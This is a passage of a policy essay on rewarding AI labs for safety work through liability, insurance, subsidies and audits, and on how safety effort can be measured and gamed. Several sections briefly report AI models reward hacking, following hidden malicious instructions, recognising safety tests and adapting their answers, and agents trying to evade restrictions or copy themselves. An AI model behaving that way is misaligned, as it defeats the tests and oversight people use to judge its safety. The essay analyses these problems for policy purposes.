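The White House Accord has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. Since the Accord has no penalties, a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

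### Paying for harm

Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mostly on lawsuits and consumer protection after harm occurs. The economic argument for this approach is that a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep spending on safety until another dollar saved less than a dollar in expected damages. The firm could choose its own methods, and no official would have to know which ones worked.

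Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide between liability and regulation:

- whether firms or regulators know more about the risks
- whether firms could pay for all the harm they might cause
- how likely firms are to escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

AI developers usually know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability. Liability may also cost less to run, because courts deal only with the cases that reach them, while a regulator has to check even firms that never cause harm. Regulation has the advantage when the harm is large or hard to trace. In a 1983 draft of his article, Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

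Liability can handle some AI harms better than others. If an airline's chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, the customer knows whom to sue and the airline can pay. If a terrorist used several AI models to help design a virus, investigators might never establish which one provided the crucial help, and no developer could compensate all the victims.

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Friedman illustrates the problem with two disasters. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay for the hurricane damage but only about 3 percent of the cost of the pandemic.

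This limit greatly reduces what the developer would spend on prevention. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The measure is worth $1.6 billion to society, but it reduces the developer's expected payments by only $50 million. If the developer also had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, the measure would be worth $25 million to it.

A reward for safety work avoids this limit, because the government pays it before any disaster and its size does not depend on the developer's assets. It also motivates a developer that thinks its models are harmless and so would barely respond to the threat of a lawsuit. But someone has to verify the safety work. By contrast, under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, a court has to establish the harm and its cause but need not judge how careful the firm was.

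### Sharing the bill

Friedman proposes shared residual liability as a solution to the limit on assets. If a frontier AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest. Insurance guaranty associations in American states work similarly, making insurers contribute when one of them fails.

Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was. Suppose a disaster costs $2 trillion and the firm responsible can pay only $500 billion. Another firm with a 20 percent share of the remaining $1.5 trillion would owe $300 billion. Reducing its share to 15 percent would save it $75 billion. If the chance of such a disaster was 1 in 1,000 each year, the lower share would be worth an average of $75 million a year. This is a kind of revenue tie, although the firm would see most of the benefit only after a disaster.

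The formula for the shares would need more work to reward safety effort. Friedman suggests basing each firm's share on the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure a firm's size more than its caution. A firm that doubled its safety work but stayed the same size would owe just as much as before.

Shared liability would also give firms a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques, since each would lose money if another failed. This is an advantage over a safety contest, which discourages sharing. Friedman expects firms to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests, if necessary, an explicit exemption from antitrust law. The exemption would have to be narrow, given how the German carmakers used their technical meetings.

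One objection is that a firm might take more risks if other firms had to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has lost everything paying for the damage itself. But a government might not want to bankrupt a developer that was close to an important safety discovery. It could instead make the other firms contribute earlier, as a loan that the responsible firm had to repay.

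Even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst disasters, and a catastrophe that destroyed every lab's prospects would leave nobody to collect from. Friedman also concedes that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely held AI firms responsible for catastrophes, the other firms would have little to fear.

Insurance could turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a cost that firms pay every year. If a policy covers up to $10 billion and the insurer puts the chance of a full loss at 1 percent a year, the annual premium has to be at least $100 million. Verified safety work that halved the chance could cut the premium by $50 million, which would give the developer a reason to spend up to that amount on the work. Friedman suggests that frontier firms could set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. The mutual could offer basic cover to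 firms that met minimum standards, more cover to those that did more, and lower contributions to those with less risk.

An insurer has a stronger reason than a tax official to check whether safety work is effective, because it loses its own money if it discounts a premium for work that is useless. For rare disasters, though, it might go decades without learning that its discounts were wrong. The premium also reflects only the harm that the policy covers, so the $10 billion policy would do little to discourage a $1 trillion disaster. Insurers may not want the business, either. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from companies' policies.

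### Rewards above a floor

Supporters of revenue ties, including Arbel, reply that governments can use them alongside binding rules or liability. The auction in the previous section combines a floor with a reward. Weitzman (2018) observes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that combining a price with upper and lower limits on the amount can work better than either one alone. A regulator can copy a pure price by making the limits very loose, or a fixed amount by making them equal, so the best combined policy is at least as good as the best policy of either kind.

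The two firms from the first section show what a combination could add. Firm B's safety costs are twice firm A's. Customers pay each firm 2 per unit, and each unit halves a firm's chance of causing a disaster. In the last row, the government pays only for units above the floor.

| | Safety from A | Safety from B | Remaining risk, compared with one firm's original risk | Firms' spending | Government's payments |
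|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 8 for every unit | 10 | 5 | 3.2% | 75 | 120 |
| Floor of 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.1% | 84.4 | 0 |
| Floor of 7.5 and reward of 8 above it | 10 | 7.5 | 0.65% | 106.3 | 20 |

The reward makes A go well beyond the floor, and it costs the government only 20 because firms earn it only for what they do beyond the legal requirement. The floor keeps B at 7.5 instead of 5, which prevents most of the risk that the reward alone would leave.

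However, a stricter floor would do slightly better in this example. If the regulator required about 8.4 units from both firms, their total spending would be the same and the remaining risk would be about 0.59 percent. The reward is more useful when the regulator does not know how strict the floor can be. At 8.4 units, B would spend about 71 instead of 56 and might leave the market. With a floor of 7.5, the regulator can let A go further without raising B's costs.

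The government could also pay the reward on every unit to help B stay in business. B would then gain 18.8 instead of losing 41.3, but the government's cost would rise from 20 to 140. Whether to spend the extra money depends on whether the public is better off with B in the market.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using rules and liability together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators lack the information to set perfect rules, and the threat of a lawsuit gives firms too little incentive to be careful because they may escape being sued or be unable to pay. A rule can prevent the worst carelessness, while liability gives firms some reason to address dangers the regulator missed.

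Some proposed rewards would undermine this combination, such as the lighter compliance requirements in Arbel's safety charter and the protection from lawsuits in an early version of California's SB 813.

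## Can safety effort be measured well enough to pay for it?

A regulator that pays for safety above a minimum level has to know how far each firm exceeds it. It can count what firms spend on safety, check what they do, or score how their systems behave. These measures are probably good enough to base payments on for everyday failures, but all three have serious gaps for rare catastrophes, and the regulator also has to trust whoever does the measuring.

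### What firms spend

An input measure counts wages, computing power and outside contracts. Tax officials can compare a lab's claim with its payroll, its invoices and the logs that record which team used which chips. These records show whether the lab spent the money, but they are weaker evidence of what the money was for.

Public estimates of safety spending are rough because outsiders do not have the records. The most useful recent figure is a count of staff rather than dollars. Olson asked four labs how many of their staff worked on safety. When they declined to say, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's version of Olson's column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and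 xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included research fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. It probably missed staff whose public profiles did not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but offered no figures of their own. Anthropic added that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

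Even an accurate headcount would leave out computing power, which is a large part of the cost of AI research. The 3.4 percent figure also doesn't show the balance between safety and capability research, because the other employees include salespeople and lawyers.

In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic named research areas and teams instead.

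Companies publish dollar figures for particular programmes. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core area, and that it was funding $2 million of outside research on AI and mental health. Neither figure is a good measure of the company's own safety budget. The $1 billion is a commitment by the foundation, which also funds work on curing diseases.

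Another approach is to look at what labs publish. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* collected the titles of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and used a language model to sort them into safety, capabilities and other topics. According to the post, DeepMind should not be compared directly with the other two, because a listing in an index of papers is different from a post on a company's website. Counting titles also gives a month's work by two people the same weight as a year's work by twenty.

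A tax credit would improve these figures, because firms would have to report their spending to claim it.

### Work with two purposes

Much of what labs do for safety also makes their products better. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, and few customers would pay for a chatbot that didn't.

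Interpretability research has the same problem to a lesser degree. A method that explains how a model reaches its decisions might expose a hidden goal or show engineers why the model keeps failing at a profitable task. The institute's survey classifies training from human feedback as immediate product safety and interpretability as forward-looking research.

A lab might spend $200 million a year on human feedback, $40 million on interpretability and $10 million on testing its models for dangerous abilities. A 25 percent credit for safety spending would be worth $62.5 million if human feedback counts and $12.5 million if it doesn't, so the definition of safety spending matters far more here than the accuracy of the accounts.

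| What counts as safety | Qualifying spending | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, interpretability and testing | $250 million | $62.5 million |
| Interpretability and testing | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| Testing only | $10 million | $2.5 million |

A lab could defend any of these definitions in good faith. In principle, the government should pay only for work that the lab would not have done anyway for commercial reasons, but only the lab could know which work that is, and even the lab may not be sure. Officials could instead count a fixed share of the cost of dual-purpose work as safety spending, say a fifth of spending on human feedback, which would be arbitrary but predictable.

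A better option may be to pay only for a short list of activities that have little commercial value. One candidate is the human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, such as complete a step in making a weapon. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed, so most of the money would go to new trials. A short list would leave out useful work on everyday safety, but customers already give firms some reason to pay for that.

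Experts also disagree about which research reduces risk. One of the institute's reviewers criticised interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Another judgment was that alignment research is inadequate as a main strategy because some of the worst harms so far have come from sycophantic models. An input measure pays for all of these lines of research equally. This is useful when nobody knows which will succeed, but it makes a rise in measured spending weak evidence that systems have become safer.

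### What firms do

A process measure records whether a firm takes particular steps, such as testing a model before release or letting employees report dangers anonymously. Auditors can check this by reading documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the tests.

The AI Safety Index is the broadest public attempt to grade AI companies in this way, although it also uses some test scores. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

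- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts, who the institute says were volunteers, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

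| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

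The grades separate the three leading companies from the rest clearly enough that a different panel would probably have separated them too. Smaller differences are less reliable. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, a gap that would decide who got the money in a contest that paid the safer of two firms. One reviewer could have reversed their order by changing a single domain grade from a D to a C.

A payment based on the overall score would also reward openness as much as preparation for extreme risks. Every company scores higher on information sharing than on existential safety. A company might therefore try to raise its overall score by publishing more documents, which costs much less than working out how to control a powerful system.

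### How far the graders rely on the firms

The index depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, along with news reports, outside test results and the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company that shows little evidence of safety work has poor practices or is just secretive. The index cannot measure some important practices at all, such as how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft.

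One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. This makes sense in an index meant to encourage openness, but a government would not want to pay firms for answering.

A company's written policies can also differ from what it does. The institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of a company. A grader who read only the policy would have missed this.

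Firms can also change their policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits, according to the institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If a government had paid these companies for following their own safety plans, they could have relaxed the plans and still been paid. A government using a process measure therefore has to specify what the plan must contain, and it needs enough expertise to do so.

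Public information about AI companies may be getting scarcer. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). New criteria and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI tests.

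These figures come from a market in which companies gain little by being open. Under a revenue tie, a firm would have to open its records to collect the reward, and a tax authority could refuse a claim that lacked evidence. The index's graders have no legal powers or money to offer, so they have to rely on what companies disclose. The index's dependence on disclosure is therefore a weaker objection to paying for processes than it first appears.

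### What outside testers see

The leading AI companies commonly let outsiders test their models, but the companies usually set the terms. The institute found that almost no company gets a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. Two companies said that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks.

OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once it is public. They need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, and the company has the final say over the contents of the document that accompanies the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on such pre-release testing and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. That is reassuring about one report, but a government could not base payments on a process that depends on the tester's goodwill and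 the company choosing not to interfere.

Timing also matters. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model. If a model could sabotage research or copy itself to another computer, an audit just before public release comes too late to address that risk. Google DeepMind made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and did not mention them in its published summary. The changes may have been harmless, but a certificate has to name the exact version that the auditor tested.

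A government could deal with most of these problems by making access a condition of payment. For example, it could require a minimum testing period, access before internal use, and the right to publish. The auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord could get similar terms.

Better access would let auditors establish whether a firm had run its tests and acted on the findings, but not how much safer the testing had made the model. Unlike bank auditors, who have long experience of which controls prevent fraud, AI auditors have very little experience of which practices prevent disasters.

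### How systems behave

Measuring results avoids this uncertainty because it assesses the finished system. Test scores are the easiest results to obtain, and outsiders who can use the model can produce them without the firm's help.

In late 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test hides malicious instructions in material the model has to read. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed them 2.3 percent of the time and a model from Nvidia did so 94.3 percent of the time.

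These gaps are easily large enough to base payments on. But the ranking depends on the test. Google models rank at the top of one and the bottom of the other, so a regulator would again have to decide how much weight to give each.

A low failure rate can also be misleading. If each batch of 15 attacks has an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 batches will succeed about 90 percent of the time. The score is a good guide to the risk for an ordinary company that receives an occasional malicious email, but a poor one to what a determined criminal can achieve. The tracker found that protections against chemical and biological misuse also weaken under sustained pressure.

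Test scores can have the same weakness as Arbel's proposed leaderboard, which a lab could climb by making its models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on a range of general tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely the results of various safety tests followed it. Results on many of the safety tests closely followed the capability score, which, as Arbel points out, makes it harder to write clear safety standards.

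More recent evidence suggests that capability explains some safety results but not all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the top seven places for reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker. Yet Stanford HAI reports that improving safety can reduce accuracy, and improving privacy can reduce fairness. A developer therefore could not improve all four at once by making its model more powerful.

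A regulator could try to remove the effect of capability from the safety score. Suppose that, across all models, a model's safety score is on average 10 plus 0.8 times its capability score.

| | Capability | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 90 | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| Lab B | 60 | 58 | 66 | +8 |

Lab A has the higher score, but Lab B scores higher than its model's capability would predict. If the government wants to reward effort, it should pay Lab B more. The market already pays for capability, so rewarding the difference between a lab's actual and predicted scores adds an incentive that the market doesn't provide.

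The public may still be better off with Lab A's model. If the test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, a refusal protects a potential victim equally well whether it comes from safety work or general intelligence. But a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. The adjusted score measures something close to safety effort, but neither it nor the unadjusted score measures total danger.

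According to *AI safety*, from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, models can also recognise some safety tests and adapt their answers, and OpenAI says its newer models do this increasingly often.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Recorded harm is the most direct measure of results because it doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles real life. It works well for frequent harms. If two chatbots each handle 10 million conversations, and one gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations and the other half as often, the regulator should expect about 100 cases from the first and 50 from the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so a regulator that could find the cases could be fairly confident that the second chatbot was safer.

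The Future of Life Institute says its index probably understates current harm, because effects such as self-harm or the loss of independent thinking are hard to count or trace to a particular company.

Catastrophes pose a different problem, because a careless firm will almost certainly have a clean record too. Suppose a careless lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful lab has a tenth of that risk. Their chances of getting through ten years without one are

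*0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%* and *0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%*.

If a regulator initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the lab is careful from 50 percent to only about 50.2 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take roughly 3,270 clean years. Combining the records of ten similar labs would cut this to about 327 years, but the regulator would learn only whether the group as a whole was careful.

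A bonus for a clean record would have almost no effect. If the government promised $100 million to any lab that went ten years without a catastrophe, a careless lab with a 1% chance of causing one in that time could expect to collect $99.0 million, and a careful lab with a 0.1% chance could expect $99.9 million. Becoming careful would be worth only $0.9 million.

Smaller incidents happen more often and can give earlier warning. For example, a regulator could count how often an AI agent tried to get around its restrictions, even if it did no damage. This helps if the same weaknesses cause both small incidents and disasters, which is plausible but unproven for AI. The regulator would also depend on firms to report the incidents, and paying them for low counts would give them a reason to underreport.

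For the worst risks, a regulator has to pay for tests and processes that it has reason to think reduce the danger. This is weaker than paying for safety itself, although governments rely on similar measures whenever they set rules for risks that have not yet caused a disaster. Larger payments make the problem worse, because a firm that can earn a billion dollars from a test has much more reason to game it than one that only has to pass.

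### Who pays the verifier?

All three measures depend on someone checking them honestly. A developer that can choose and pay its own auditor will tend to prefer one that is easy to satisfy, which gives auditors that want to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

Financial ties between AI firms and their outside testers vary. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on what they conclude. OpenAI reports no financial ties with METR or with the US and British government institutes that test its models, apart from giving them free use of its models for testing. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. There is no sign that this has helped Nvidia, which had the worst result in the test of hidden instructions. A large government payment would put more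 pressure on all of these relationships.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020), who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, proposed a way to use private verifiers without leaving developers in charge. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes AI firms must achieve, and each firm has to buy oversight from a private regulator. These regulators compete for customers by finding better or cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government supervises them.

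The main attraction is that competition among private regulators could bring in money and talent that governments struggle to provide. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on all fields of science, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The main danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings, but see more hope in the private organisations that certify medical devices.

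The state-approved verifiers in California and Connecticut are a voluntary version of this idea.

### Paying verifiers for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of a regulatory market to show that paying verifiers for each unsafe firm they catch fails to keep them strict.

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator can be careful or lax. A careful regulator invests in good tests and detects 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a lax one detects none. The investment leaves the careful regulator 1 unit worse off than a lax one. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to develop their systems safely.

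In the main example, an unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster. If a regulator catches it, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Bova and colleagues chose these values so that companies left alone would be unsafe even though society would prefer them to be safe. Over time, companies and regulators copy others that do better.

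The government can pay regulators 1.2 units in one of two ways. Under a "bounty", a regulator gets the money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", it gets the money by default and loses it if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
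| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies adapt to their regulator. Under a bounty, a careful regulator scares companies into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing to cover its costs. It does better by becoming lax, and companies then become unsafe again. A larger bounty does not solve this, because a regulator that catches nobody collects nothing, whether the bounty is 1.2 units or 100.

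Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment when companies behave well, and the lax one loses it. A regulator gains by being careful as long as the payment exceeds the 1 unit that good tests cost. Many, but not all, regulators in the simulation became careful. When companies are safe regardless, as in the first row, a lax regulator earns more, so regulators may become complacent until unsafe behaviour returns.

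Paying regulators more makes more of them careful, but it can also lead them to slow down companies whose risks society would accept. In the model, companies' behaviour came closest to what society wanted at a detection rate of about 60 percent. A government that did all the inspections itself at the same detection rate would stop more unsafe behaviour, but would also slow down many more of the companies that society would prefer to leave alone.

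The same reasoning applies to auditors in a revenue tie. If the government paid them for every false claim they found in applications for a safety credit, a good auditor would discourage false claims and so reduce its own income. A steady fee that the auditor loses if it misses a false claim would avoid this problem.

However, the fee only works if someone discovers the misses, and Bova and colleagues assume that the government always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a share *q* of them. A lax regulator then keeps its payment *g* with probability *1 − q*, while a careful one receives *g* but pays 1 unit for good tests. Being careful is worthwhile only if

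*g − 1 > g(1 − q)*, or *g > 1/q*.

The payment has to exceed 2 units if the government discovers half of the misses, and 100 units if it discovers one in a hundred. Complaints and lawsuits would expose many of an auditor's mistakes about everyday harms. But an auditor could approve a model that poses a catastrophic risk and probably never see it cause a disaster, so *q*, the share of misses discovered, could be very small for these risks.

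The government can raise *q* without waiting for a disaster. It could have a second team re-examine a random sample of approved models, or plant dangerous flaws in models and see which auditors find them. Either check would require the government to employ people who understand frontier models about as well as the auditors do. Bova and colleagues similarly argue that a regulatory market needs a government able to monitor AI companies on its own.

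## Would firms game the measure?

A firm games a measure when it raises its score without a matching gain in safety. It can do this without lying. If a bonus depends on certain tests, a lab may move its best engineers to the failures those tests detect and leave other dangers unaddressed. Its score will rise, but its systems may be no safer.

### Paying for part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on creative thinking.

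In an AI version of the model, a lab divides its safety work between *x*, which the regulator measures, and *y*, which it does not. Measured work might be fixing failures that a standard test detects, and unmeasured work might be looking for dangers that nobody has a test for. The same people and chips can do either, so the cost depends only on the total, *x + y*. The lab earns *α* for each unit of measured work and *β* for each unit of unmeasured work. Its gain is

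*αx + βy − C(x + y)*.

Moving a unit of work from *y* to *x* leaves the cost unchanged and changes the gain by *α − β*. If *α* is larger than *β*, every such move increases the gain, so the lab keeps moving work until *y* is zero.

Suppose the market pays 2 per unit for either kind of work, and the cost is *(x + y)²/2*. The lab does 2 units in total and does not care how it divides them, so it might do one of each. If the government adds a reward of 8 per unit of measured work, the lab does 10 units of measured work and no unmeasured work. With a reward of 0.1, the lab would also do no unmeasured work, but it would do only 2.1 units of measured work.

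Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured work is essential, it can be best to pay a fixed fee and no bonus. They think this helps explain why people who renovate their homes rarely offer the builder a bonus for finishing on time. The builder might finish sooner by taking less care over details.

The result depends on labs doing some safety work without a bonus. If a lab already ignores the dangers nobody measures, a bonus for measured work cannot make it neglect them further. A badly designed bonus could therefore do the most harm at the labs that now do the most unmeasured work.

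The model also assumes that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. In practice, one may make the other cheaper. Tools that a lab builds for standard tests, for example, might help its researchers look for new dangers. This changes the result. Let the cost be *x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy*, where *k* is positive if the two kinds of work compete for the same resources and negative if they support each other. As long as the lab does some of both, it chooses

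*x = (α − kβ) / (1 − k²)* and *y = (β − kα) / (1 − k²)*.

When *k* is negative, raising *α* increases both. The table shows the effect of a reward of 8 for measured work when the market again pays 2 for either kind.

| | Measured work, before and after | Unmeasured work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 1.3 → 10 | 1.3 → 0 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 2 → 10 | 2 → 2 |
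| They support each other (*k* = −0.5) | 4 → 14.7 | 4 → 9.3 |

A weak reward does less damage when measured and unmeasured work compete only partly. In the first row, a reward of 1 would halve the unmeasured work and a reward of 2 would eliminate it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for the best reward. If measurement is accurate and another unit of measured or unmeasured work is worth *b₁* or *b₂* to society, the formula implies that the lab's total earnings per unit of measured work should be

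*α = b₁ − k(b₂ − β)*.

If both kinds of work are worth 10 per unit, the lab should earn 10 per unit of measured work when the two kinds are independent and 14 when they support each other as in the last row. Paying more than the measured work is worth makes sense in the second case because it also leads the lab to do work that the government cannot pay for directly.

Nobody has estimated *k* for AI labs. In the short run it is probably positive, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and a lab has a limited number of chips. Over several years a lab can hire and train more people, so the two kinds of work compete less.

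### Relabelling in China

A reward for spending encourages a simpler kind of gaming called relabelling, in which a firm reports money it would have spent anyway under a category that earns the reward.

The best evidence on how common this is comes from InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts the corporate tax rate to 15 percent for firms that do enough research. The normal rate was 33 percent for Chinese-owned firms before 2008 and has been 25 percent for all firms since. From 2008, large firms had to spend 3 percent of sales on research to qualify, medium firms 4 percent and small firms 6 percent. They also had to employ enough graduates, sell high-tech products and pass a special audit.

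Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. Many firms reported just enough research spending to reach the tax-cut threshold for their size. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates without the programme, began to cluster at their 3 percent threshold only after the 2008 reform ended those rates. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the clustering.

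Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. Chen and colleagues found that firms' other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold. At large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research they had to report. Some of the drop could reflect real savings or more careful bookkeeping, but the researchers' estimates barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop did.

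An estimated 24.2 percent of the research spending that participating firms reported was other spending relabelled as research, according to a model fitted to the records of large firms. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the 10th percentile to 42.3 percent at the 90th. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled the most. Real research also increased, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

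The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, not of the increase. Relabelling accounts for much more of the increase. A firm that would have spent 100 without the programme might spend 116 and report about 154. Its reported research would then rise by 54, of which only 16, or a little under a third, would be real. (This combines an average with a median, so it is only a rough guide.)

The programme may still have been worthwhile. Chen and colleagues calculate that its benefits exceed its costs if doubling research at every firm that does any would raise each firm's productivity by at least 6.9 percent through spillovers from other firms' research. Other studies put the figure at about 20 percent. Safety research also has large benefits for outsiders, so a safety credit could be worth having even if firms relabelled much of their spending.

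Firms gamed the programme where checking was weakest. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms misreported sales. China's value-added tax system records invoices from both sides of a transaction, which makes expenses hard to invent, but moving a real expense from one category to another was much easier.

### Is a modest subsidy worth gaming?

Arbel considers relabelling a real concern but doubts it would be common. Labs already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies to it, especially when exposure would damage their reputations.

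The Chinese firms only had to put some of their expenses in a different category, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this cost them 9.8 percent of the research spending it saved them. An AI lab would not have to redirect any money either, since it could claim the credit for capability work it was already doing.

But Arbel is right that the size of the subsidy matters. Chen and colleagues simulated a threshold of 6 percent and found that lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent increased the relabelled share of research by almost 10 percentage points. They also simulated an American-style credit of 20 percent on research above a base amount. If relabelling was as costly as under InnoCom, firms did none. This supports Arbel, because the 25 percent safety credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed is not much larger.

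But relabelling was costly under InnoCom partly because officials could concentrate their audits on the firms that applied. If the credit were open to every firm, the same auditors would have to cover more firms. The table shows how much this matters, using Chen and colleagues' measure of the tax revenue a government gives up for additional real research.

| Scheme | Share of reported research relabelled | Relative cost of real research |
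|---|---|---|
| InnoCom | 24% | 2.5 |
| Credit with effective audits | None | 0.15 |
| Credit with weaker audits | 24% | 4.13 |

The credit and InnoCom cost the same when firms relabel about 14 percent of the research they report under the credit.

There are few frontier AI firms, so tax officials could audit each of them closely. But safety work is much harder to tell from capability work than research is from office equipment, as the earlier example of training from human feedback showed. Arbel's argument is therefore most convincing for a credit on a short list of clearly defined activities. It does not apply to large rewards, such as a 10 percent price advantage on $10 billion of sales, which would be worth a lot of effort to obtain.

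### The untested side of the car

Car safety ratings show what can happen when a test covers only part of a product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, crashes new cars and publishes ratings that buyers use. In 2012 it introduced a difficult test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Thirteen carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

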